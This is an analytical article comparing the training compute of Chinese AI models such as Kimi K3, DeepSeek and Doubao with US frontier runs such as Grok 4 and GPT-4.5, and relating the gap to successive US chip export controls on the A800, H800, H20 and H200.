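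K3's post-training may have been large enough to change the total. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one. During training and evaluation, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where the model can practise tasks. If each sandbox hosted one attempt of 50,000 tokens and all were used for training, the attempts would add about 2.1e24 FLOP at eight operations per active parameter, or a tenth of the pre-training compute. With 200,000 tokens per attempt, they would add 8.5e24 FLOP, or nearly 40%. Nobody outside Moonshot knows the real average length, and some sandboxes were used only for evaluation, so these figures show only that this kind of training could have added a significant amount of compute, whereas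 for R1 the amount was negligible.

### The large runs of 2024

The table doesn't show clear growth, because GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus and Doubao-pro all date from 2024 and have estimates above 1e25 FLOP. It would show clear growth if it started with DeepSeek-V3.

GLM-4-Plus has the largest estimate, at 3.6e25, but that figure deserves little weight. It is apparently imputed from benchmark scores, and errors like those in Epoch AI's tests on Chinese models would put the true figure anywhere from 8e24 to 3.2e25. The estimate also implies that Zhipu tripled its training compute between January and August 2024, then cut it by a factor of eight for GLM-4.5. That is another reason for doubt, though such a drop is possible if a company switches to a design that needs less compute.

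The estimate for ByteDance's Doubao-pro is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI based it on the parameter count and dataset size and labelled it high-precision. To reach 2.5e25 FLOP, Doubao-pro would need about 420 billion active parameters if it was trained on 10 trillion tokens, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B, or 280 billion if it was trained on 15 trillion. Either figure is far higher than for any other model in the table. Doubao-pro is closed, so outsiders can't confirm its size from the weights, as they can for DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. But ByteDance very likely had the chips for such a run. When Epoch AI searched for models above 1e25 FLOP, it exhaustively reviewed seven developers known to have enough hardware for large-scale training, and ByteDance was the only Chinese company among them.

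Other Chinese developers were training at close to 1e25 FLOP by then. Epoch AI describes Yi-Lightning, a 2024 model from the start-up 01.AI, as just under that level, and Qwen2.5-72B was not far below it. Huawei's Pangu Ultra was trained with 1.1e25 FLOP in 2025. So even excluding GLM-4-Plus and Doubao-pro, Chinese labs were training models in 2024 with about as much compute as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro in 2026.

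### Did the largest Chinese runs stand still?

If Doubao-pro took 2.5e25 FLOP, the largest Chinese training run known in July 2026 was about the same size as the largest in 2024, or a little smaller. Epoch AI finds that training compute for AI models in general grows 4.4-fold a year. At that rate, it would have grown tenfold over the same period, even counting from the last day of 2024.

Dropping the questionable estimates makes the growth look faster, but it stays slow:

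- Without GLM-4-Plus and Doubao-pro, the record went from GLM-4's 1.2e25 in January 2024 to about 2.2e25 for K3 in July 2026, growth of roughly 1.3-fold a year.
- Without GLM-4 as well, it went from Qwen2.5-72B's 7.9e24 in September 2024 to K3's 2.2e25, or roughly 1.75-fold a year.

The second comparison also leaves out Pangu Ultra, because it covers only the start and end of the period. Most of the growth between those points came with K3. Pangu Ultra used 1.1e25 FLOP, about 40% more than Qwen2.5-72B, and in June 2026 LongCat-2.0 was still near Pangu Ultra's level, at 1.0e25 FLOP. If K3 trained on less text than its competitors, much of the remaining growth disappears too.

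According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues in its K3 report that open models had advanced quickly in reinforcement learning and in the compute they use when answering, but had barely scaled up pre-training, with most still at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot was promoting a model with 2.8 trillion, so it had an interest in describing the field this way. Total parameters are also a poor measure of training compute. DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Pro, for example, differ by a factor of 2.4 in total parameters and 3.0 in compute. Still, the FLOP estimates broadly fit Moonshot's argument. Between V3 and K3, the labs that published their figures mostly kept active parameters below 50 billion and trained on more text.

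The best reason to doubt a standstill is that the companies most likely to have run the largest training jobs don't publish enough to estimate their compute. The table includes none of the models ByteDance has released since Doubao-pro, such as Seed2.0 in early 2026. If ByteDance had only doubled Doubao-pro's compute by mid-2026, its largest run would have been 5e25 FLOP, more than twice the central estimate for K3. The table also omits Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and the range for Qwen3-Max reaches nearly as high as K3. The table therefore gives a minimum for the largest Chinese run at each date, and this minimum may be much further below the true figure in 2026 than in 2024, when the table included ByteDance.

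It's fairly likely that the largest documented Chinese training runs grew little from 2024 to mid-2026, but quite uncertain whether this is also true of the largest runs overall, including any undocumented ones. A credible parameter and token count for one of ByteDance's recent flagship models would do more to resolve this than a more precise estimate for K3.

### Growth within each lab

Compute trends at individual labs differ from the trend in the overall maximum. DeepSeek's training compute rose from 1.0e24 FLOP for V2 in May 2024 to 3.3e24 for V3 and 9.7e24 for V4-Pro in April 2026, or about 3.3-fold a year overall. Growth slowed after V3, as the first threefold increase took seven months and the second took sixteen. Between V3 and V4-Pro, the number of training tokens grew 2.2-fold and the number of active parameters only 1.3-fold.

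Assuming K3's training corpus was of ordinary size, Moonshot's compute grew six- or sevenfold in the year from K2 to K3, faster than DeepSeek's, with active parameters accounting for a factor of 3.2. On that assumption, Moonshot is the only lab here whose documented compute outpaced the general 4.4-fold trend over a full year, though it started low, since K2 was one of the smallest flagship runs in the table. If K3 was instead trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was, it used 3.2 times as much compute as K2, and Moonshot grew no faster than DeepSeek.

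Z.ai's training compute rose 1.5-fold in the seven months between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, a pace of roughly twofold a year. Increases in tokens and active parameters contributed about equally. GLM-5 still used less compute than the company's model from January 2024.

By contrast, Alibaba's open flagship Qwen3.5-Plus probably took less than half as much training compute as Qwen2.5-72B, its dense predecessor from 17 months earlier. This isn't good evidence that Alibaba was running short of compute, because its largest model in 2025 was the closed Qwen3-Max. The estimated range for Qwen3-Max's training compute runs from slightly less than Qwen2.5-72B's to more than twice as much.

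## How large is the compute gap with US frontier runs?

The largest US training run with a published estimate is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5e26 FLOP and still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026. Kimi K3 took about 2.2e25 FLOP, so Grok 4 used roughly 23 times as much compute. The compute lag is about three years, since K3 came out in July 2026 with about as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023.

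Grok 4 is only a rough guide to the US frontier because the developers of the best US models of 2026 haven't disclosed their training compute. Those models may have used less compute than Grok 4 or several times more.

### Estimates for US models up to 2025

Apart from Grok 4, the figures and confidence labels below come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list.

| Released | Model | Estimated FLOP | Confidence label | Basis |
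|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | Low-precision | Training hardware and duration |
| Dec 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores and known hardware |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 3.8e25 | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | High-precision | Parameters and tokens |
| Feb 2025 | Grok-3 | 4.6e26 | High-precision | Apparently training time, hardware and xAI's statements |
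| Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | Low-precision | Apparently benchmark scores |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | Speculative | Likely size of earlier Claude models |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | about 5e26 | None given | Not stated |

The table lists 1.5e26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, which is near the top of the range Epoch AI considers probable (5e25 to 2e26 FLOP).

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too low because it is estimated from benchmark scores. This method underestimates the compute of models that perform poorly for their size of training run, and GPT-4.5 seems to have been one. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

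Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also points to a higher figure. It uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for GPT-4.5's pre-training, but a footnote suggests that the real cost was only slightly below Grok 4's, which was roughly $500 million. If a dollar bought as much compute in both runs, GPT-4.5 took between 2e26 and 5e26 FLOP, or three to eight times the figure in the table. OpenAI used to scale up compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT, so half a step up from GPT-4 would be tenfold, or 2.1e26 FLOP, which fits the lower end of that range.

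### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

If GPT-5 had followed the old pattern, its pre-training would have taken about 1e27 FLOP, according to Transformer. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, but doesn't give a figure.

Until about September 2024, labs typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the new reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models then let a lab get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

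This shows that OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but it could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks it didn't have time. Post-training at that scale takes many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and experiments take more compute on a larger model because the model has to run through its practice tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. OpenAI hasn't confirmed Epoch AI's explanation, but it fits the timing well.

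Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 therefore likely took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final training run took less, so the smaller run isn't a sign that OpenAI was short of compute.

The saving was also likely to be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, it equals pre-training compute after eight months, and after that a lab can't scale it further without a much larger total budget. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

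A graph that OpenAI later published of its base models' perplexity supports this account. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text and is closely related to the loss. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure despite being almost three years apart, while GPT-6.2 does far better than GPT-5.2, as one would expect if OpenAI held back on pre-training until late 2025 and then scaled it up again. However, perplexity can't be converted into FLOP, because better data and methods also lower it. The comparison with GPT-4 may also be off, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved to GPT-4o.

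### The US models of 2026

No developer or research institute seems to have published a training compute estimate for any closed US frontier model released in 2026. By mid-November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, had covered the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but apparently not its training compute. The available estimates are a few informal guesses based on hardware.

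Two of these guesses are for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. In the forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, Ryan Greenblatt first guessed 1e27 FLOP, then lowered the guess to about 5e26. Greenblatt based the lower figure on an Amazon data center with roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, which could perform 1.7e27 8-bit operations a month at full speed, and assumed that Anthropic used a third of the site for three months at 30% utilisation. A commenter on the same post assumed about 300,000 of these chips for three months at 40% utilisation and got 1.3e27.

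Vladimir Nesov also uses 1.3e27 in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, for a model he thinks is probably Mythos 5. This adds little support, because he may well be the commenter. All of these figures describe what Anthropic could have done with its chips, and nobody outside the company knows what share went into one run.

OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the hardware as Grace Blackwell NVLink72, according to Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến*. Soha takes Huang to mean 100,000 complete systems, which is almost certainly a misreading. Each system is a rack of 72 GPUs that draws about 140 kilowatts, so 100,000 racks would need about 14 gigawatts, while the largest AI data center known to Epoch AI has about 1.1 gigawatts.

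Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says that training lasted 90 to 120 days and cost $500 million to $1 billion. The article gives no source for the duration, and the cost isn't separate evidence because the article calculates it from that duration at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour.

If the duration is right, the hardware method gives a very rough estimate. Nesov puts the 4-bit speed of each of the chip's two dies at 5e15 operations per second. Speed halves each time precision doubles, so the whole GPU should reach about 5e15 in 8-bit arithmetic and 2.5e15 in 16-bit. At 30% to 40% utilisation, 100,000 GPUs would perform between 6e26 and 2e27 FLOP. If reinforcement learning took up most of the time and utilisation was only 10%, the total could be as low as 2e26. These figures assume that every GPU worked on the final run for the whole period, which OpenAI hasn't said.

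### Rumours about model size

Claims about parameter counts are even harder to check. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors that the largest models today have about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions in China's most advanced models. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* attributes this to meeting minutes that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed. The commenter on Greenblatt's post had suggested 800 billion active parameters for Mythos three months earlier, so Liang could have been repeating a number already in circulation.

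Taken at face value, 800 billion active parameters and 35 trillion training tokens would mean 1.7e26 FLOP, about eight times K3's compute. But a lab with that much compute would probably use more text too. At the commenter's ratio of 120 tokens per active parameter, training would require 96 trillion tokens and 4.6e26 FLOP, or 21 times K3's compute.

scaling01 reports a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters in total and writes that SpaceX AI, OpenAI and Meta are working on models of that size. Even if this is true, total parameters don't determine the compute. A 10-trillion-parameter model as sparse as K3 would have about 370 billion active parameters, while one that activated an eighth of its network, as Nesov assumes, would have 1.25 trillion. On 35 trillion tokens, the first would take 7.8e25 FLOP and the second 2.6e26.

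Executives who might know the models' sizes also disagree with each other. According to another comment on Greenblatt's post, Elon Musk estimated Anthropic's Opus at about 5 trillion parameters. scaling01 cites Michael Truell, who runs the coding company Cursor, as saying that Opus and GPT models are similar in size to Cursor's 1.5-trillion-parameter model. They may have had different versions of Opus in mind, but their figures differ by a factor of about three, so neither is a good basis for an estimate.

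### The ratio to the best models

The estimate that Grok 4 used 23 times as much training compute as K3 is uncertain on the Chinese side because Moonshot hasn't published K3's token count. If K3 trained on about as much text as its competitors, the ratio is between 22 and 28. It would be 16 if K3 trained on 50 trillion tokens, and 52 if it trained on no more text than Kimi K2.

Choosing a different US model changes the ratio much more. In the 2.5 years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI, which gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples. Over the same period, the compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. The best models were no longer necessarily the ones trained with the most compute. The clearest example is xAI's Grok models, which Epoch AI considers probably inefficient for their size. A forum comment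 in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests this may be because Grok 4 had too few parameters to make good use of the available compute.

| US model | Estimated FLOP | Ratio to Kimi K3 | Source of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8e25 | 1.7 | Imputed from benchmarks |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | 3 | Apparently imputed from benchmarks |
| GPT-4.5 | 2e26 to 5e26 | 9 to 23 | Comparison with Grok 4's cost |
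| Claude Opus 4 | 5e25 to 2e26 | 2 to 9 | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | 5e26 | 23 | Published estimate |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5e26 to 1.3e27 | 23 to 59 | Forum guesses from hardware |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2e26 to 2e27 | 9 to 91 | Chip count and unsourced duration |

Claude Opus 4, a leading US model from a year earlier, probably used less than ten times as much training compute as K3. But the fairest comparison is with Mythos Preview, which was the best US model when K3 came out and was only three months older. Its ratio to K3, between 23 and 59, is also among the least certain in the table. I would guess the true ratio for the best US models in mid-2026 was between 10 and 60, and a single credible token count from Anthropic or OpenAI could narrow that range a lot.

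According to the same unconfirmed minutes, DeepSeek got comparable results with about a twentieth of the computing power of leading US companies. If this ratio refers to final training runs, multiplying DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 9.7e24 FLOP by 20 gives 1.9e26 for the US models, which is believable for 2025 but low for 2026. The ratio could just as easily refer to the companies' total computing power, and would then give no information about any single run.

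### The gap in time

The most direct way to measure the compute lag is to compare the release dates of models trained with similar compute. K3 used about 2.2e25 FLOP and came out 40 months after GPT-4, which used about 2.1e25. The estimates are too uncertain to establish so close a match, because GPT-4's figure is a low-precision estimate and K3 reaches it only if Moonshot trained on at least 34 trillion tokens. If K3 fell slightly short, the lag at GPT-4's level is longer than 40 months, unless another Chinese model had already reached that level.

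ByteDance's Doubao-pro, at an estimated 2.5e25 FLOP, may have passed GPT-4's training compute in 2024. If so, the lag at that level was between 10 and 21 months. Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, from August 2024, would make the lag 17 months at most, but its compute estimate is much less reliable.

The lag in July 2026 was probably at least two and a half years with or without the 2024 models, unless ByteDance or another secretive lab has completed a much larger run. Counting those models shortens the time it took a Chinese lab to reach GPT-4's level, but no documented Chinese run has used much more compute since. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about 5e25 FLOP in December 2023, and no Chinese model with a compute estimate had matched that by K3's release 31 months later.

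The other way is to convert the ratio $R$ into years as $\ln R / \ln g$, where $g$ is the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6. For Grok 4 and K3, the formula gives 3.12 / 1.61, or 1.9 years. The result depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth | Lag for a ratio of 23 | Lag for a ratio of 59 |
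|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 34 months | 45 months |
| 4-fold | 27 months | 35 months |
| 5-fold | 23 months | 30 months |
| 6-fold | 21 months | 27 months |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a ratio of 23 implies a lag of 23 months, compared with the 40 months found by matching K3 with GPT-4. Most of the difference arises because the formula assumes that both runs happened at the same time, but Grok 4 came out a year before K3. The 23 months cover only the US frontier's growth from K3's level to Grok 4's, and adding the 12 months between the two releases gives 35. The other five months arise because GPT-4 was unusually large for its time. A fivefold trend that runs through Grok 4 would have been at only about 1.2e25 FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released.

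Mythos Preview and K3 are close enough in date that the extra year doesn't apply, but the fivefold growth rate makes the lag look too short because it describes the largest runs rather than the best models. The guesses for Mythos Preview imply that compute grew 24- to 62-fold in the 37 months after GPT-4, or 2.8- to 3.8-fold a year. These slower rates again give a lag of about three years. The two methods are therefore broadly consistent, though this result isn't independent confirmation because it uses GPT-4 as the starting point.

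Some lags have no end date yet, including the one at 1e26 FLOP, which had reached 17 months when K3 came out. Epoch AI's extrapolation puts about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027, but no Chinese model has been documented above it so far.

How long a Chinese lab will need to reach Grok 4's compute depends on how fast Chinese training compute grows. Starting from K3, it would take about 1.6 years if Moonshot's training compute kept growing sevenfold a year, as it may have done between K2 and K3. It would take 5.6 years at 1.75-fold a year, one of the estimates of growth for the largest Chinese runs since 2024.

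Smooth growth in training compute is a poor assumption for a single lab. xAI increased its training compute 15-fold in about six months, from 3.0e25 FLOP for Grok-2 to 4.6e26 FLOP for Grok-3. A Chinese lab with enough chips could close most of the gap with Grok 4 just as quickly.

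## How did the gap change with each round of export controls?

At the end of 2024, more than two years after the United States began restricting AI chip exports to China, the largest US training run with a published estimate used only two to four times as much compute as the largest Chinese one. The ratio jumped to roughly 20 or more in February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. The jump came from an increase in US training compute, because no new rule could have slowed Chinese training that suddenly. The controls covered the H100 chips that xAI used, so they may still have kept Chinese labs from matching Grok-3.

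The effect of any one rule is hard to see in the size of training runs, because Chinese labs could keep using the chips they already owned and Nvidia twice designed new chips that fell just below the limits.

### The chips

The rules rate a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, but its TPP stays the same because each number has half as many bits.

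Link speed in the table is how fast a chip exchanges data with its neighbours, which matters when a training run is split across thousands of chips. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip reads its own memory, and it often limits how fast a model can generate text. The H100 and H200 figures come from *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*, and the H20 figures come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*.

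| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion/s) | TPP | Link speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 5,000 | 600 GB/s | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | Licence normally refused from October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 5,000 | 400 GB/s | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | Free until late 2023 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | Licence normally refused from October 2022 |
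| H800 | 989 | 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | Free until late 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | Free until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

### October 2022: speed combined with interconnect

The first round was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, said it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation and surveillance. Its rule covered chips with a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second and a score of at least 4,800 on the measure later called TPP, which a chip reaches at 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The A100 narrowly met both conditions. Exporters needed a licence for such chips, and the Bureau would normally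 refuse it.

The chip limits took effect on October 21, 2022. Nvidia and AMD had already received notices in late August restricting their sales to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Since a chip had to meet both conditions to fall under the rule, Nvidia could comply by slowing only the links. It sold Chinese customers the A800, whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second (Guru3D), and then slowed the H100's links in the same way to make the H800. The H800 kept the H100's full 16-bit speed, so its TPP was more than three times the rule's threshold. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) calls this a specification error in the controls and says it enabled DeepSeek's rise.

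Slower links between chips make training harder, and DeepSeek had to write special software to work around them. But V3's training run still achieved about 35% utilisation, so the rule seems to have taken up engineering time without much reducing the computation DeepSeek got from its chips.

DeepSeek trained both V3 (3.3e24 FLOP) and R1 (4e24 FLOP) on H800s. The larger Chinese models of 2024 included Zhipu's GLM-4, at 1.2e25 FLOP, and ByteDance's Doubao-pro, at an estimated 2.5e25 FLOP. Neither company seems to have said which chips it used. At V3's utilisation, 10,000 H800s could have finished a run of Doubao-pro's size in about 12 weeks, so the first round of controls still allowed training runs on the scale of GPT-4.

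### October 2023: total performance and performance density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this loophole. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), released on October 17, explains that certain uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The rule dropped link speed as a criterion, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Most of it took effect a month after its release.

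The rule also introduced performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processor in square millimetres. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Chinese companies could have bought larger numbers of weaker chips and combined them, so officials probably wanted to lower the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600. A lower limit alone would also have covered gaming chips and old data center chips, so the Bureau added a density limit. Newer designs fit more computing into the same area, so this limit separates them from old ones.

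A data center chip needed a regular licence if it met either of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92

Somewhat weaker data center chips needed only a notification to the Bureau 25 days before export, though the Bureau could still object. This applied to chips with a density below 5.92 that met either of these conditions:

- a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6
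- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia responded with the H20, which did not require even the notification. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below 2,400, so only the density limit of 3.2 applied. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the H20's density as 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis noticed at the time how closely Nvidia had followed the limits.

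The H20 uses the same processor as the H100, with an area of about 815 square millimetres, but much of it is switched off. The unused area still counts when calculating density, which helps keep the H20 under the density limit. A chip with the same speed but an area below about 740 square millimetres would have exceeded it.

For pre-training, the H20 was a much bigger step down than the H800 had been. An H100 or H800 does 6.7 times as much arithmetic per second as an H20. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s could process V3's pre-training text in 54 days, while the same number of H20s would have taken about a year at equal utilisation. A lab could finish in 54 days with about 13,700 H20s, if it could get and power that many. The difference might be slightly smaller in practice, because the H20's links are faster than the H800's, which should raise its utilisation.

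The H20 is better suited to generating text, because it reads its memory faster than the H100 does. The think tank ECIPE says the chip has ample memory and bandwidth. This made it useful for running models for users and for the part of reinforcement learning in which a model writes out its attempts. RAND also says the chip enabled new reasoning capabilities.

The 2023 rule also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, by CSET's count, and required licences for Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they were based. Chinese companies could still legally rent chips from foreign cloud companies.

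CSET expected Chinese companies to fall back on stockpiles and weaker chips, at least in the short term. The best evidence that they did is Kimi K2, which Moonshot trained on H800s and released in July 2025, about 20 months after sales of the chip had to stop. K2's training used 3.0e24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3's. By then, Huawei had trained Pangu Ultra on its own Ascend chips, using 1.1e25 FLOP. Alibaba and Z.ai have generally not named the chips they used to train their 2025 models, so it isn't clear whether anyone pre-trained a flagship on H20s.

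### December 2024 and January 2025: memory, the diffusion rule and Zhipu

The next controls, in December 2024, were aimed partly at China's own chip production. The United States restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. This memory consists of stacked chips mounted next to the processor. The restriction applied to memory sold separately, so Nvidia could still ship H20s with the memory already attached.

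Sources disagree about how much this hurt. RAND says that news of the restriction leaked in July 2024 and that Chinese firms stockpiled enough memory to meet their needs for the next few years. But *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked memory. These accounts conflict unless most of the stockpile belonged to companies other than Huawei. Either way, the rule would have affected training runs only indirectly and with a delay, by limiting the supply of Chinese chips.

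In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing for advanced chips to most of the world and capped how many some countries could import. One purpose was to keep chips from reaching China through other countries. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with it, so it can have had little effect on the size of any Chinese training run.

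The Bureau also added Zhipu to its Entity List that month. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company any US-controlled product, including ones that other Chinese companies can buy freely. Zhipu was already barred from buying Nvidia's best chips, and the listing also ended its legal access to the H20.

This makes Zhipu, now Z.ai, a rough test case, since DeepSeek and Moonshot weren't listed. Zhipu's training compute grew about twofold a year between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, nearly as fast as DeepSeek's, which grew 2.3-fold a year between V3 and V4-Pro. Moonshot's may have grown much faster. GLM-4.5 took less compute than Zhipu's January 2024 model, but training compute for Alibaba's open models also fell, and Alibaba wasn't listed. With so few models, a moderate effect of the listing could easily go unnoticed.

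### April 2025: the H20

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, and shipments stopped. That summer the administration agreed to approve sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended this as selling China Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. ECIPE interprets the reversal as a bargain in which the United States offered limited access to chips and China offered rare earths and access to its market.

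The licence requirement stayed in place. In October 2025, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* noted that the US government had approved H20 exports only in limited quantities. The Chinese government also blocked imports of the chip. McGuire thinks the block was almost certainly a tactic to get permission for better chips.

A few months without H20s were unlikely to affect the size of pre-training runs, because labs plan these runs well in advance and the H20 was poorly suited to them. The interruption could have limited reinforcement learning and the number of users a lab could serve, but estimates based on parameters and pre-training tokens don't include either. The next flagships with published parameter and token counts were GLM-5 in February 2026, at 6.8e24 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April, at 9.7e24. Both were larger than their labs' previous models.

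### From December 2025: the H200

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its MI325X, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, according to the legal news site JD Supra. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a formal rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Under the rule, the Bureau judges each license application individually instead of normally refusing it. One condition is that the chip must also be commercially available in the United States.

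The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). The H200 is well within both limits, but Nvidia's B30A, a version of its newer Blackwell chip designed for China, is not. The Institute for Progress puts the B30A's performance at more than 18 times the older export threshold, which would mean a TPP of at least 28,800.

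For training, the H200 is close to an H100 with better memory. Both contain the same processor, as the Institute for Progress points out, and exceed the older threshold almost tenfold. Access to the H200 would give Chinese labs back the arithmetic speed they lost when they lost access to the H800, with links more than twice as fast as the H800's.

Large chip sales could raise the maximum size of Chinese training runs within months. McGuire considers a scenario in which Nvidia exports three million H200s in 2026 and four Chinese companies get 750,000 each. At 35% utilisation, one company's share could match Grok 4's training compute in about three weeks. Utilisation would probably be lower on a cluster that large, and no company would use all its chips for one run, but a tenth of them at the same utilisation could do it in under eight months.

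Nothing like this had happened by mid-2026. On the day the Bureau posted the rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited a remark by White House AI adviser David Sacks that China was rejecting the H200. Shipments were reportedly still minimal in July 2026, and it is unclear whether they increased later in the year.

Kimi K3 came out that same month. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* (2026) reports that Moonshot ran one of its benchmarks on an H200 and on a chip from an unnamed alternative vendor. It ran another on an L20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China. Moonshot therefore had access to at least some H200s, possibly in a data center abroad, but the benchmarks don't show whether it trained K3 on them. If it used H200s for a run of about 2.2e25 FLOP, it probably didn't get them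 under the new policy, which had been in force for only six months.

### The largest runs at each stage

For each date, the table compares the largest US run with a published estimate to the largest Chinese run. It leaves out GLM-4-Plus because that model's estimate is unreliable. Doubao-pro has its own column because its estimate looks better founded but nobody outside ByteDance can check it.

| Date | Controls by then | Largest US run | Ratio with Doubao-pro | Ratio without it |
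|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | A800 and H800 just restricted | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | not yet clear | 4 |
| December 2024 | Memory restricted | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | 2 | 4 |
| April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | Grok-3, 4.6e26 | 18 | 38 |
| December 2025 | H200 sales announced | Grok 4, 5e26 | 20 | 42 |
| July 2026 | Few H200s delivered | Grok 4, 5e26 | 20 | 23 |

Almost all the change happened between December 2024 and April 2025, and it was due to Grok-3 alone. The ratio in the last column falls from 42 to 23 because of Kimi K3. It might have fallen earlier. Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, could have taken anywhere from 6.5e24 to 1.9e25 FLOP to train, and the upper end would make the December ratio 26.

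The table depends heavily on xAI's models, which may have used their compute inefficiently. If we compare Doubao-pro with Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, the ratio is about 6 instead of 18. The compute estimate for Opus 4 is speculative, but it suggests that the gap grew much less than the table shows. The last two rows also probably understate the gap, because the best US models of 2026 have no published compute estimates.

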